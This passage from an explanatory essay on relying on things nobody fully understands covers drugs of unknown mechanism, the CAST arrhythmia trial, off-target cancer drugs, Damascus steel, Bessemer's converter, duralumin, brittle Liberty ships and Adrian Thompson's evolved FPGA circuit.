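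Propofol's three figures differ by less than a factor of two, so they support the claim that it acts in several places more than the claim that the GABA-A receptor is unimportant. Kale and colleagues also accept that a small effect on one channel might matter more to a patient than a large effect on another. Mice without HCN1 still lose consciousness on propofol, but they need about 47 percent more of it. MK-801 blocks the NMDA receptor, ketamine's main target, more selectively than ketamine does, but it does not anaesthetise rodents. Halothane and isoflurane compete with each other at a potassium channel called TASK, yet their effects in whole animals add up, which should not happen if that channel alone produced anaesthesia.

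Kale and colleagues propose repeating that last test at other receptors. Researchers would mix a drug that strongly affects a receptor with one that affects it more weakly. If the mixture produced less anaesthesia than expected, that receptor would be a good candidate for an important site. The case for many sites is now stronger than the case for one, although Jurd's mice suggest that some drugs produce some of their effects mainly through a single receptor.

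Anaesthetists have managed without the answer partly because they know a lot about doses. For instance, MAC falls by about 6 percent with each decade of age. Like the gardener's formula for the height of a plant, this is a shallow explanation that gives useful predictions. They also watch the patient throughout the operation and adjust the dose, so the reliability of anaesthesia depends on them as well as on the drug.

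### How many medicines nobody can explain

People who cite medicines as a precedent for relying on opaque AI often suggest that unexplained drugs are common. *A Decade in a Systematic Review* (Seal, Trapotsi and colleagues, 2024) repeats a popular estimate that 7 to 18 percent of drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have no defined molecular target. A target is the molecule, usually a protein, that a drug acts on to produce its effect. *Identifying mechanism-of-action targets for drugs and probes* (Gregori-Puigjané, Setola and colleagues, 2012) gives the same estimate, taking the 7 percent from a review by Jürgen Drews and the 18 percent from work by John Overington and colleagues, who could not assign a target to that share of drugs.

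Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues found far fewer when they checked. A database of 1,382 approved drugs listed no main target for 127 of them. The team excluded 44 that were diagnostic agents, were applied to the skin, or did not act through a protein, and 5 more that were very large molecules. For the other 78, they used a computer program to compare each drug's structure with compounds known to act on more than 2,500 targets, and they searched the literature for evidence. The database's owners also updated it during the study. This left 13 drugs with no plausible target, less than 1 percent of those in the database. Most of the others already had published targets that were missing from the database.

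The number of drugs that nobody understands is probably higher than 13. Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues point out that finding a target does not establish a mechanism, because a drug may bind to a protein without producing its benefit that way, or may need several targets at once. A database can also list the wrong target. Pharmacologists had accepted that benzquinamide, a drug for nausea, acted on histamine and muscarinic receptors, but the team found no substantial effect on either. The drug did bind to dopamine receptors, which were already linked to vomiting. One of the drugs without a reasonable target was metformin, which doctors widely prescribe for type 2 diabetes.

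### How researchers find drugs

Researchers also disagree about how often people discover drugs by starting from a target. *Is Target-Based Drug Discovery Efficient?* (Sadri, 2023) reviewed about 32,000 articles and patents from the past 150 years and found that only 9.4 percent of approved small-molecule drugs came from target-based assays, in which researchers choose a protein and test compounds against it. But target-based approaches produced 78 (about 70 percent) of the 113 first-in-class drugs that the FDA approved from 1999 to 2013. First-in-class drugs are the first to act on a new target or biological pathway.

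Much of the difference comes from which drugs they counted. Sadri's total includes drugs from long before the 1980s, when it became practical for biologists to isolate and copy individual proteins. The 113 are all recent and leave out the many later drugs that resemble an existing one. They also include biologics, such as antibodies, which Sadri's figure for small molecules excludes. Biologics accounted for 33 of the 78 target-based drugs. Without them, the target-based share falls to 45 of 80, or 56 percent.

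Different definitions explain some of the rest. In the count of 113, a project was target-based if it began with a hypothesis about a target, even if its chemists started from a known compound and never screened a large collection. Sadri counted only drugs that came from target-based assays. Definitions also differ for the alternative, phenotypic discovery, in which researchers look for an effect on cells, animals or people without choosing a target. Seal and colleagues report a count by David Swinney and Jason Anthony that credits phenotypic methods with 28 of 50 first-in-class small molecules from 1999 to 2008, and target-based methods with 17. In the count of 113, only large screens of mostly random compounds qualified as phenotypic, and only 8 drugs came from them.

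Another 25 of the 113 came from compounds already known to have some useful effect. Varenicline, which helps smokers quit, derives from cytisine, a plant compound whose nicotine-like action researchers had known since 1912. Starting from something that works and improving it is selective retention, though these chemists knew far more about their materials than a bow maker did. How a drug was discovered is weak evidence of how well anyone understands it now. Aspirin would count as discovered without a target, but pharmacologists now understand it better than many drugs that started with one.

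### What a randomized trial can establish

Regulators can approve a drug without knowing its mechanism because a randomized trial measures its effect directly. In a trial published in 1988, researchers gave 17,187 people with suspected heart attacks either aspirin or a placebo, chosen at random. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything else, including risks nobody has thought of. Over five weeks, 804 of the 8,587 people on aspirin died of heart attacks, strokes or other vascular causes, compared with 1,016 of the 8,600 on placebo.

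The death rates were 9.4 and 11.8 percent, a difference of about 2.5 percentage points. To judge whether luck could explain this, a statistician divides it by its standard error:

SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the death rates in the two groups, and n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. The standard error is about 0.47 percentage points, and the difference is more than five times as large. If aspirin had no effect, chance would produce a gap this big less than once in a million trials. The calculation doesn't depend on platelets or prostaglandins, so it would have been just as convincing if Vane had never explained how aspirin works.

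A trial's result applies to the patients, doses and period it covered. A trial can easily miss rare harms. If a drug kills one patient in 10,000, there is about a 74 percent chance that it will kill no one in a trial that gives it to 3,000 people. Researchers also cannot test every combination of drugs that patients might take. Terfenadine, an allergy drug that went on sale in the United States in 1985, was safe for most people. But the antifungal ketoconazole and the antibiotic erythromycin block the liver enzyme that breaks it down, and patients who took either with terfenadine could develop dangerous heart rhythms. Once pharmacologists knew about the enzyme, they could predict trouble with other drugs that block it, without waiting for each combination to harm a patient.

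*Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)* notes that the FDA does not require a known mechanism to approve a drug that is safe and has some efficacy. The US labelling rule for older drugs, *Specific requirements on content and format of labeling for human prescription drug* in eCFR (an online edition of federal regulations), requires the label to state when a drug's mode of action is unknown, as does the rule for newer labels. But the older rule generally requires adequate and well-controlled studies to support the uses listed on the label. It also requires manufacturers to add a warning once reasonable evidence links the drug with a serious hazard, even if nobody has proved that the drug is the cause.

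The label for modafinil, which the FDA approved in 1998 to keep people with narcolepsy awake, says that how the drug does this is unknown, and then describes some clues. Modafinil blocks the transporter that removes dopamine from the spaces between nerve cells, and it does not keep mice awake if they lack this transporter. But haloperidol, which blocks dopamine receptors, stops amphetamine from keeping rats awake and does not stop modafinil from doing so. The label also warns that modafinil can make hormonal contraceptives less effective, because it increases the activity of an enzyme that breaks them down. Pharmacologists can therefore answer one important what-if question about modafinil without knowing how it keeps people awake.

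### A good explanation and more deaths

Trials are also useful when doctors think they know why a drug works. After a heart attack, some patients have frequent extra beats, in which a lower chamber of the heart contracts too early. These patients are more likely to die suddenly, and extra beats can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that stops the heart from pumping. Cardiologists had drugs that suppressed the extra beats, and they reasoned that doing so would save lives.

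Starting in 1987, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this reasoning with three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine. Before random assignment, doctors gave patients the drugs openly to find one that suppressed their extra heartbeats. Only patients who responded, about 75 percent of those recruited by March 1989, entered the main trial. According to Veeva's copy of the trial's registry record, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, the organisers stopped encainide and flecainide in April 1989 because too many patients were dying. Journal Watch (1991) reported that after an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on these drugs (8.3 percent) had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5 percent).

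| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbed heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

Before the comparison began, the drugs had passed a test of reliability in each of these patients by suppressing the extra beats. But they failed at what mattered to the patients, which was keeping them alive. The explanation was wrong to assume that suppressing the extra beats would help patients survive. Both drugs slow the electrical signals in the heart, and in a heart with scars or a poor blood supply, slower signals can start the dangerous rhythms that doctors were trying to prevent. The organisers stopped the moricizine part of the trial in August 1991, also because of excess deaths.

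Philosophers disagree about how general the lesson is. Jeremy Howick uses the case to argue that doctors should trust statistical evidence over reasoning from mechanisms. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* discusses a reply by Bennett Holman, who thinks the case cannot support so broad a conclusion because drug companies' financial interests had distorted the evidence. Another reason for caution is that doctors already had good statistics before the trial. Those statistics were about extra heartbeats, and the trial was better evidence because it counted deaths.

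Doctors then had to decide which other patients the result applied to. Everyone in the trial had had a heart attack, and few had received the now-routine treatments to restore blood flow. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that cardiologists went too far in extending the warnings to people with other structural heart problems, such as a thickened heart muscle. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* adds that later trials excluded such patients, so they provided no evidence that could have corrected the warnings. *Narrow therapeutic index drugs* describes a check on a different group, people whose abnormal rhythms begin in or near the heart's upper chambers. Six-year survival was similar in 236 patients who took flecainide and 154 patients from a research clinic. But the comparison was small and not randomized, and some of the data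 came from the drug's manufacturer.

A randomized trial does not by itself show whether its result holds for people it did not enroll. To find out, researchers have to run another trial or argue from the mechanism. If scars and poor blood supply made flecainide dangerous, patients with healthy hearts should be safer, and doctors now choose who receives it on roughly that basis.

### Cancer drugs that did not need their targets

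Drugs can also work for a reason other than the one their makers give. Lin, Giuliano and colleagues (2019), in *Off-target toxicity is a common mechanism of action of cancer drugs*, studied drugs in or approaching clinical testing. Developers believed that each drug killed cancer cells by acting on a particular protein. The researchers used CRISPR, a gene-editing tool, to remove that protein from the cells and then added the drug. If the developers were right, the drug should have lost its effect. The Hospitalist reports that all ten drugs still killed the cells. The cells also grew normally without the proteins, which earlier studies had found they needed to survive.

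Those studies had mostly used RNA interference, which reduces the amount of a protein by destroying the RNA that a cell uses to make it. This method often affects other genes as well. An earlier paper, *CRISPR/Cas9 mutagenesis invalidates a putative cancer dependency targeted in on-going clinical trials*, found the same for a protein called MELK. Cells from all 13 cancer cell lines tested could grow without it, and a drug designed to block it was stopping cell division by acting on something else. *The role of MELK in cancer*, a review from September 2026, still discusses MELK as a possible target. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that cells in a dish may not behave like tumours in a patient, so MELK could still matter in the body. Even then, the original explanation of how the drug killed cells in the laboratory would be wrong.

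Lin and colleagues also note that 97 percent of drug-cancer pairings that reach clinical trials never win FDA approval. They suggest that checking targets more carefully could spare patients some of these failures. A developer who is wrong about a drug's target may choose the wrong patients for a trial, because doctors often select people whose tumours contain a lot of the protein the drug is meant to block.

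The team found that the real target of one of the drugs, OTS964, is a protein called CDK11. *On-target toxicity limits the efficacy of CDK11 inhibition against cancers* (Julian, Crozier and colleagues, 2025) describes how they found it. The researchers grew cancer cells that had become resistant to the drug and looked for what had changed. Every resistant line had a mutation in CDK11. When they put the same mutations into cells that had never been exposed to the drug, those cells became resistant too.

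Once they knew the right target, they found that cells missing one copy of a stretch of chromosome 1, which includes the genes for CDK11, were especially sensitive, so doctors might predict which tumours would respond. They also made a more selective CDK11 blocker, MEL-495R, that patients could take by mouth, but it was widely toxic in mice. Using mice engineered to separate the effects of blocking CDK11 from the drug's other effects, Julian and colleagues found that blocking CDK11 caused the harm, so making the drug still more selective would not remove it.

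## What did metalworkers know before there was a science of metals?

Smiths had no way to find out which ingredient of a metal mattered, as cancer researchers could when they removed a protein from a cell to see whether a drug still worked. A smith could choose his ore, or a supplier he trusted, and control how hot he made the metal, how he hammered it and how fast he cooled it. He judged heat by the colour of the glow. Steel is iron with a small amount of carbon, usually under 2 percent, but he could not measure the carbon, detect elements present in a few parts per million, or see how the crystals in the metal fitted together.

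Smiths still got a long way by keeping the methods that worked. According to Coriell's *Precipitation Hardening of Metal Alloys*, a short history of work at the US National Bureau of Standards, the Romans knew every important commercial alloy of the late nineteenth century except cast iron.

### Damascus steel

Damascus swords have a pattern of pale swirls on an almost black background. Smiths forged them from wootz, a high-carbon steel that Indian steelmakers melted in closed crucibles and sold in cakes of about 2.3 kilograms. The best blades date from the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Smiths probably stopped making finely patterned blades around 1750, and metallurgists argued for the next two centuries about how they had made them.

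In the 1990s John Verhoeven, a metallurgist, and Alfred Pendray, a bladesmith, learned to make blades that matched museum pieces on the surface and under the microscope. Verhoeven, Pendray and Dauksch reported in *The Key Role of Impurities in Ancient Damascus Steel Blades* (1998) that the pattern depended on traces of elements that combine readily with carbon, especially vanadium. Forty parts per million were enough, or less than a tenth of a gram in each cake.

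The pale lines are bands of cementite, a hard compound of iron and carbon. Molten steel freezes into branching crystals, and the vanadium collects in the last liquid left between the branches. Forging flattens these vanadium-rich regions into sheets. The smith then heats and hammers the blade many times, but never gets it quite hot enough to dissolve all the cementite. Verhoeven's team thinks vanadium slows the dissolving, so the particles in the sheets stay larger and gather more carbon each time the steel cools. In one blade the particles still looked randomly scattered after 27 rounds of forging, but after 70 they had lined up in clear bands.

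The team also measured the impurities in seven old blades, three of them from a museum in Bern:

| Blade | Vanadium (parts per million) | Manganese (parts per million) |
|---|---|---|
| Bern sword 7 | 145 | 150 |
| Bern sword 9 | 50 | under 100 |
| Bern sword 10 | 270 | 300 |
| Old B | 40 | 100 |
| Figiel | 40 | 200 |
| Voigt | under 10 | 500 |
| Kard (a Persian-style knife) | 60 | 100 |

Six of the seven had enough vanadium, though two barely did. The Voigt blade had almost none, but manganese can also produce bands, and 200 parts per million of manganese had been enough in experiments. The results fit the theory well, but all seven blades had bands, so the measurements cannot show whether old blades without bands lacked these elements.

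Verhoeven and colleagues suggest that this explains how smiths lost the craft. A cake with vanadium looks like a cake without it, so a master could teach his apprentices how to heat, forge and grind a blade, but not how to pick the right cake. If the mine that supplied the good ore ran out, smiths would have followed the same steps and got plain blades. They would then have had no reason to keep teaching a method that no longer worked, and no one would have remembered it if suitable ore turned up again. The team could not check this because it had no measurements from the old Indian ore deposits. The researchers found the missing ingredient themselves only because they happened to use a commercial iron made from a Quebec ore that contains vanadium.

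Parts of this story are open to doubt. *Damascus Steel and Crucible Steel in Central Asia* (2000) describes Central Asia as a major producer of crucible steel, with a workshop at the ancient city of Merv, so the exhaustion of one Indian mine may not explain the loss everywhere. It also credits the Russian metallurgist Pavel Anosov with reproducing Damascus steel in the nineteenth century. Verhoeven's team objects that modern bladesmiths have been unable to make such blades using Anosov's published method or several later ones, including one from Jeffrey Wadsworth and Oleg Sherby. Kiel University's *The Great Verhoeven* page covers their long quarrel with Verhoeven.

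Researchers also disagree about what the vanadium does. Helmut Föll has proposed that it forms tiny carbide particles, on which cementite then grows. Verhoeven, Pendray and colleagues reply in *Damascus Steel Revisited* (2018) that steels with chromium or manganese developed bands without any such particles. They also found that the bands were 93 micrometres apart in an ingot cooled slowly and 71 micrometres apart in one cooled quickly. Slow cooling leaves wider gaps between the branches, so this supports the idea that the pattern begins as the ingot freezes. It is weaker evidence against Föll's theory, because his particles would form in the same gaps. Other elements can also replace vanadium. Knife Steel Nerds' *Damascus, Steel and Knife Properties* describes a bladesmith, Spencer Sandison, who adds niobium instead.

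The world probably lost less than the legend of these swords suggests. Near the cutting edge, the three Bern swords measured between 23 and 37 on the Rockwell C hardness scale, while a modern kitchen knife is usually above 55. Smiths lost a way to make a beautiful pattern, and even when they knew how, probably only a small share of Indian crucible steel ended up in well-patterned blades.

### Bessemer's converter

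In August 1856 Henry Bessemer told a meeting in Cheltenham that he could make malleable iron and steel by blowing air through molten pig iron, the high-carbon iron that comes out of a blast furnace. The oxygen burned away the carbon and silicon, which kept the metal hot without other fuel. He could convert five tons in under half an hour, while Sheffield's steelmakers needed two weeks to make a 50-pound batch.

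In his autobiography, Bessemer recalls selling £27,000 worth of licences within a month. The Dowlais ironworks in Wales paid £10,000 of this, after its chemist had tried the process in a shed and liked the result. The licensees built converters at Dowlais, Manchester, Glasgow and Butterley in Derbyshire, but the trials were "most disastrous". Ordinary British pig iron contained phosphorus, which the air blast did not remove and which makes steel brittle when cold.

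Bessemer had avoided the problem probably because his pig iron happened to be low in phosphorus. He had asked a London founder for a few tons, and the founder had sent what he was using that day, a grey iron from Blaenavon in Wales. Bessemer never suspected that pig iron from elsewhere would behave so differently. He later thought the lining of his converter had helped too, since he had used clay or firebrick, while his licensees used sand or a similar stone rich in silica. But firebrick also contains a lot of silica, so the iron probably mattered much more.

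The licensees had good reason to trust their iron. For about seventy years ironmasters had turned pig iron into sound bars by puddling, or stirring the molten metal in a furnace with iron oxide. Puddling moved much of the phosphorus into the waste slag, so an ironmaster could make good bars all his life without learning that his pig iron contained something harmful.

Bessemer hired a professor of chemistry to analyse the iron that went into the converter and the metal that came out. He tried to remove the phosphorus with hydrogen and other gases, metal oxides and various salts, but for about eighteen months nothing worked. He then sent for pure Swedish pig iron and made good steel from it, which showed that the process was sound and the British iron was at fault. Chemists at the Woolwich arsenal reached a similar conclusion. According to extracts from Bessemer's book on the Bibliomania website,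 they found that the process removed silicon but not phosphorus or sulphur.

He still needed a British supply. In Bibliomania's *Bessemer steel and colonel eardley wilmot*, Bessemer describes a company at Workington that had very pure ore but made pig iron full of phosphorus. The furnacemen were adding slag from puddling furnaces to help the ore melt, which put back the phosphorus that the puddlers had taken out. Bessemer had them use shale instead.

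Too much oxygen from the air blast caused a separate fault that made the steel crumble when hot. EBSCO's account of the process credits Robert Mushet with fixing this in 1856 by adding spiegeleisen, a manganese-rich pig iron, to remove the oxygen.

These measures avoided phosphorus without removing it, so steelmakers had to pay more for ores that were low in it. Two cousins, Sidney Gilchrist Thomas and Percy Gilchrist, solved this problem in the late 1870s by lining the converter with a lime-rich material and adding lime to the charge. Burning turns phosphorus into an acidic oxide, and lime, which is alkaline, binds the oxide and holds it in the slag. Silica cannot do this because it is also acidic. By then Bessemer and his partner had bought back the original licences for £32,500, £5,500 more than they had received for them.

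### Duralumin

The recipe for duralumin, a strong aluminium alloy, shows another problem with not knowing why something works, although it never failed in this way. *Alfred Wilm and the beginnings of Duralumin* (2004) describes how Wilm, an engineer, was looking for a better aluminium alloy in a military project near Berlin. In 1906 he was adding copper and other metals to aluminium and trying to harden the alloys as smiths harden steel, by heating them and quenching them in water. The quenched metal was soft. When he tested it again some days later, it had become much harder while lying in the laboratory.

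Manufacturers relied on a change in duralumin that no one yet understood. *Age Hardening of Aluminium* notes that Zeppelin builders adopted the metal for airship frames in 1911, and Simcoe (2015), in *Pioneers in Metals Research*, says that Germany built nearly 100 giant Zeppelins with it. When Paul Merica and two colleagues at the US National Bureau of Standards studied duralumin in 1919, they found no earlier attempt to explain the change.

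In *Heat Treatment of Duralumin*, Merica, Waltenberg and Scott varied the ingredients and the treatment one at a time. Heating, quenching and ageing hardly changed the strength of alloys with magnesium but no copper. Alloys with copper alone became 30 to 36 percent stronger than the same alloys in their soft state, and those with both became 45 to 110 percent stronger. The only temperature Wilm's papers mentioned for heating before quenching was about 450 °C, but the best results came from 500 to 525 °C. At higher temperatures the metal blistered and became weaker.

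Their theory was that hot aluminium dissolves more of a copper compound, CuAl₂, than cold aluminium does, much as hot water dissolves more sugar. Slow cooling gives the surplus time to separate into coarse particles, which leave the metal soft. Quenching traps the surplus in solution, and over the next few days it comes out as many very fine particles, which make the metal hard. The theory explained why metal heated to a higher temperature before quenching, which dissolves more of the compound, hardens more afterwards. It also explained why ageing at 200 °C first hardens the alloy and then softens it, as the particles merge and become too large.

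Nobody had seen the particles, and Merica's team found no difference between fresh and aged samples under a microscope. They admitted that the evidence was "largely of an indirect nature". Their best evidence was that a freshly quenched sample gave off a burst of heat when warmed to about 250 to 275 °C, as expected if a trapped compound were coming out of solution. Samples that had already aged at 100 to 150 °C gave off little or none. X-ray measurements detected the particles almost twenty years later.

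Metallurgists could use the theory to search for other alloys that would harden in the same way. They needed a metal that dissolved more of some ingredient when hot than when cold, and they could identify one from its phase diagram, a chart of what dissolves in what at each temperature. Coriell reports that in the roughly fifteen years before the theory, researchers had found only one other such alloy system and had not published it. By 1932 Merica could list more than a hundred combinations based on fourteen metals. Robert Mehl, a later metallurgist, said that before Merica "the worker did not know where to look". Aircraft makers' demand for light alloys probably helped too, but it's hard to see how demand alone could have produced so many combinations based on so many different metals.

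### Ships that broke in the cold

By the 1940s there was a science of metals, and shipyards bought steel to written specifications. American yards had to build cargo ships faster than German submarines could sink them, so they welded hull plates together instead of riveting them. They built over 2,700 Liberty ships, a standard wartime cargo vessel, and by 1944 a yard took about six weeks to finish one. In January 1943 the Schenectady, a new welded tanker that had just completed its sea trials, broke in half at its dock in Portland, Oregon, when the air temperature was 23 °F (−5 °C).

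A Navy board later examined the records of 4,694 welded merchant ships of several types. According to TWI, a British welding institute, 970 of them, or about one in five, had fractures. Most were minor. *In defense of Henry J. Kaiser's WWII ship quality* (Cushing, 2016) points out that only 25 ships fractured right across the main deck or bottom. Eight of them were lost at sea, and structural failures killed 26 people. Time reported serious failures in 62 of the 1,917 Liberty ships delivered by February 1944. So the fleet was very reliable at staying in one piece, but much less reliable at avoiding cracks.

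The timing of the cracks was a clue. *Investigation of the National Defense Program* (1944), by the US Senate's Special Committee Investigating the National Defense Program, lists 679 cases of structural damage, 510 of them on Liberty-type ships. Of the 679 cases, 424 (62 percent) happened between December and March, a third of the year.

When a crack starts in warm steel, the metal at its tip stretches, which absorbs energy and helps stop the crack. In the cold, the crystals in many steels split before they can stretch, and the crack can run through a plate almost at once. Engineers call this change the ductile-to-brittle transition. They can measure it with the Charpy test, in which a pendulum breaks a small notched bar and the tester records the energy the bar absorbed.

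Williams and Ellinger (1949), in *Investigation of Fractured Steel Plates Removed from Welded Ships*, applied this test to plates from 48 damaged ships. They defined a plate's transition temperature as the temperature at which a bar absorbed 15 foot-pounds (about 20 joules). The average for plates from Liberty ships was about 25 °C, so many hulls were brittle even in mild weather. Most fractures happened between 30 and 40 °F (−1 and 4 °C). Cold alone did not break the ships, since each fracture they examined had started at a notch that concentrated stress, such as a hatch corner, a ladder opening or a bad weld.

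Most of the plates had met their specifications, which set limits on strength and ductility. Laboratories measured both by slowly pulling a smooth bar apart at room temperature, so the test did not cover notches, sudden loads or cold. Williams and Meyerson (1949), in *Investigation of Fracture in the T1 Tanker Capitan*, reported on a ship that broke in two in December 1948, after the air temperature had fallen from 69 to about 35 °F in half a day. Its steel also met the standards. According to the report's covering letter, the industry had not recognised notch sensitivity as an important part of steel quality when the yard bought the steel.

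The same grade of steel had served well in riveted ships. The Senate committee compared a riveted hull to a patchwork quilt, in which a tear stops at the edge of a patch. A welded hull is in effect one piece of metal, so a crack can cross from plate to plate. Shipbuilders reduced the danger by rounding off hatch corners and fitting riveted straps to stop running cracks. These changes, along with better welding and design, had curbed the fractures by 1946, while researchers were still working out why some steels were more brittle than others.

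Brittle fractures continued after people knew about brittleness, because suppliers don't provide tough steel unless a specification requires it. In 2002 a crack more than 20 feet long opened in the cargo ship Lake Carling in the Gulf of St Lawrence. According to Professional Mariner's *Hull crack in bulker suggests wider problem with brittle grade-A steel*, Canadian investigators warned that other ships might have the same kind of steel.

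### Why experience did not reveal what mattered

Three of these products failed after changes that no one had thought important. Bessemer's licensees used different iron, the shipyards changed how they joined the plates, and the swordsmiths may have lost their ore. Statisticians call this distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which people tested a thing and those in which they use it. Conditions stayed the same for duralumin, but without an explanation its makers got a slightly weaker metal than the recipe could have given and missed many other alloys.

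Long experience would have taught smiths little about the importance of the ore, because people learn what matters mainly by seeing it vary. If every cake of steel that reached Damascus had come from the same ore, no smith could have compared it with steel that lacked vanadium. If the ore did vary, a smith would have made some good blades and some plain ones, but he would have seen no difference in the cakes to explain why, and might well have blamed his fire or his hammering.

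Ironmasters had decades of evidence that their pig iron was good, but all of it came from puddling, which removed phosphorus. Shipbuilders had similar evidence for their steel, but it came from riveted hulls, in which cracks could not travel far. In both trades the old method controlled a danger without anyone having intended it to, so the danger went unnoticed and no one checked whether the new method controlled it too.

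Investigators found the causes by deliberately varying one thing. Bessemer kept his process and changed the iron, and Williams and Ellinger broke bars of the same steel at different temperatures. A craftsman could do this too, but he could vary only what he could recognise and control.

### What the craftsmen got right

Some of the craftsmen's rules contained knowledge of cause and effect. Wootz, a high-carbon steel, often contained about 0.1 percent phosphorus. In steel with that much carbon, phosphorus forms a compound that melts at forging heat, so the cake breaks up under the hammer. In 1722 the French scientist Réaumur reported that Paris blacksmiths could not forge wootz.

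Verhoeven and colleagues had the same trouble until they packed their ingots in iron oxide scale and baked them for 10 to 12 hours at 1,100 to 1,200 °C. This gave each ingot a skin of nearly pure iron, which held the rest together during forging. Pendray later obtained an old, partly forged bar from an armoury in India that had been treated the same way. Its maker could have known that baking an ingot would keep it from cracking without having heard of phosphorus. This is a correct answer to a what-if question, and the Paris smiths could have tested it if anyone had told them.

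British steelmakers had rules like this too. Sheffield firms added manganese to their steel every day. In the chapters hosted on Bibliomania, Bessemer calls it the "well-known remedy for red-shortness", the tendency of steel to crack when red hot. Mushet's cure for the new process therefore used what steelmakers already knew. The rule worked in a five-ton converter as it had in small crucibles because manganese removes oxygen in both.

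So craftsmen understood part of what they were doing, if understanding means being able to predict what a change would do. They could predict the effects of steps they had varied themselves, such as the length of a baking or the addition of manganese. But they could not account for a trace element they had no means of detecting, and they could seldom tell whether a rule would hold for a metal they had never worked. Merica's theory let people make predictions about unfamiliar metals, which is why it led to so many new alloys.

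The scientists who recovered the Damascus pattern also relied on craft knowledge. In recollections published by Iowa State University, Verhoeven says that when the bladesmith Pendray first telephoned him in 1988, Pendray had been working on the problem for several years and had made hundreds of ingots in a home-made furnace. By then Pendray had read Wadsworth and Sherby's account of how to make the blades and thought it was wrong.

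## What did engineers find when they analysed a circuit that had evolved?

An engineer with a reprogrammable chip, unlike a swordsmith, can read every setting, switch off any part and run the circuit again a few seconds later. In the 1990s Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used selective retention to produce a circuit on such a chip. It worked, but he did not know how, so he began to analyse it.

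### A chip that a computer can rewire

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip made of small cells whose functions and connections depend on bits stored in memory. A computer can turn it into a different circuit by writing new bits. Thompson's chip, the Xilinx XC6216, had a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Each cell could perform a simple logical operation, such as outputting 1 only when both inputs were 1, and could pass signals to its four neighbours. Thompson used a corner of 10 by 10 cells. Each cell took 18 bits to configure, so a string of 1,800 bits described a whole circuit. The number of possible strings, 2¹⁸⁰⁰, has 542 digits.

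A genetic algorithm searches among such strings by selective retention. It scores a population of strings, makes new ones by combining pieces of the better ones and flipping a few bits at random, and repeats. Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes a search that started with 50 random strings. In each generation the computer kept the best string unchanged and bred 49 new ones, with higher-scoring strings more likely to be parents. Each new string had 2.7 flipped bits on average.

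The computer scored each string by loading it into the real chip and measuring how the chip behaved, instead of simulating it. Any physical property of that chip could therefore affect the score, including those that chip designers normally ignore.

### Telling two tones apart

The circuit had to distinguish two square waves, which are voltages that switch between high and low. One repeated 1,000 times a second and the other 10,000 times. Ideally, the output would stay at 5 volts for one wave and 0 for the other. This would be easy with a clock to time the waves, but Thompson supplied no clock and no components outside the chip. A cell responds in a few billionths of a second, far less time than either wave takes to repeat. Many people thought the task was impossible.

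For each test the computer played ten half-second tones, five of each kind, in random order. It added up the output voltage during each tone and gave the circuit a score:

fitness ∝ | k₁ × (total for the 1 kHz tones) − k₂ × (total for the 10 kHz tones) |

Thompson set the constants k₁ and k₂ so that a circuit that merely copied its input to its output would score zero. In earlier experiments, which had failed, he had counted only whether the output was above or below the threshold for a logical 1. The new score rewarded partial progress, since a slightly bigger difference in average voltage could raise a circuit's score slightly.

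| Generation | Output of the best circuit |
|---|---|
| 0 | A constant 5 volts, whatever the input |
| 220 | Roughly a copy of the input |
| 650 | Mostly high for 1 kHz, still a copy for 10 kHz |
| 1,400 | Mostly high for 1 kHz, mostly low for 10 kHz |
| 2,800 | Low for 1 kHz, high for 10 kHz with rapid glitches |
| 3,500 | Correct except for occasional spikes |
| 4,100 | Correct, with no visible spikes |

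During the experiment, the output reversed, so that the other tone gave the higher voltage. This didn't lower the circuit's score, because either order was scored the same. Thompson worked on another project while the experiment ran, and stopped it at generation 5,000, after two to three weeks and about 250,000 tests. Success after that many attempts was little evidence that anyone understood the result.

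Thompson wrote that the signals at around generation 2,550 would have looked "utterly absurd to a digital designer". A logic gate is a small group of transistors that amplifies voltages. Designers follow rules that keep it fully on or fully off so they can treat its output as ones and zeros, but the experiment did not enforce those rules.

He explains that to design a circuit like his on paper, a person would have to solve equations for the electrical behaviour of every piece of metal and silicon in it at once. Engineers avoid this by dividing a circuit into parts, limiting how the parts can affect one another, and using each finished part as a unit in something larger. They can usually explain their circuits because they consider only kinds they can explain.

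### Cells with no wire to the output

Thompson began his analysis by finding out which cells the circuit needed. A program chose a cell at random, fixed its output at 0 or 1, and tested the circuit again. If performance fell, the program released the cell. Otherwise it left the cell fixed and tried another. Thompson finished the search himself, watching an oscilloscope for several minutes at a time to catch rare spikes. He found that only 32 of the 100 cells were necessary. Researchers now use a similar method to study the insides of neural networks.

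A few of the 32 cells had no connected path to the output. Holding one of those in the top left corner at a constant value caused only stray pulses or a slight delay. Doing the same to one at the bottom right badly damaged performance, although no other cell used its output. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling.

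He then tested the circuit under new conditions. For tones between the original two, the output was a steady 0 volts below 1.6 kHz, a steady 5 volts above 4.5 kHz, and a mixture of the two in between. The chip's case had stayed within 5 degrees of about 31 °C during the experiment, and the circuit worked perfectly across that range. At 43 °C, with a light bulb beside the chip, the output for the 10 kHz tone occasionally dropped briefly to 0 volts. At 23.5 °C, with the laboratory windows open on a cool evening, the output for the 1 kHz tone occasionally rose briefly to 5 volts.

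When Thompson loaded the same string into a different corner of the chip, its score fell by about 7 percent. Another member of the final population came within 0.1 percent of perfect there, and after 100 more generations the population had recovered completely. Performance also got worse in a later test on another chip of the same model.

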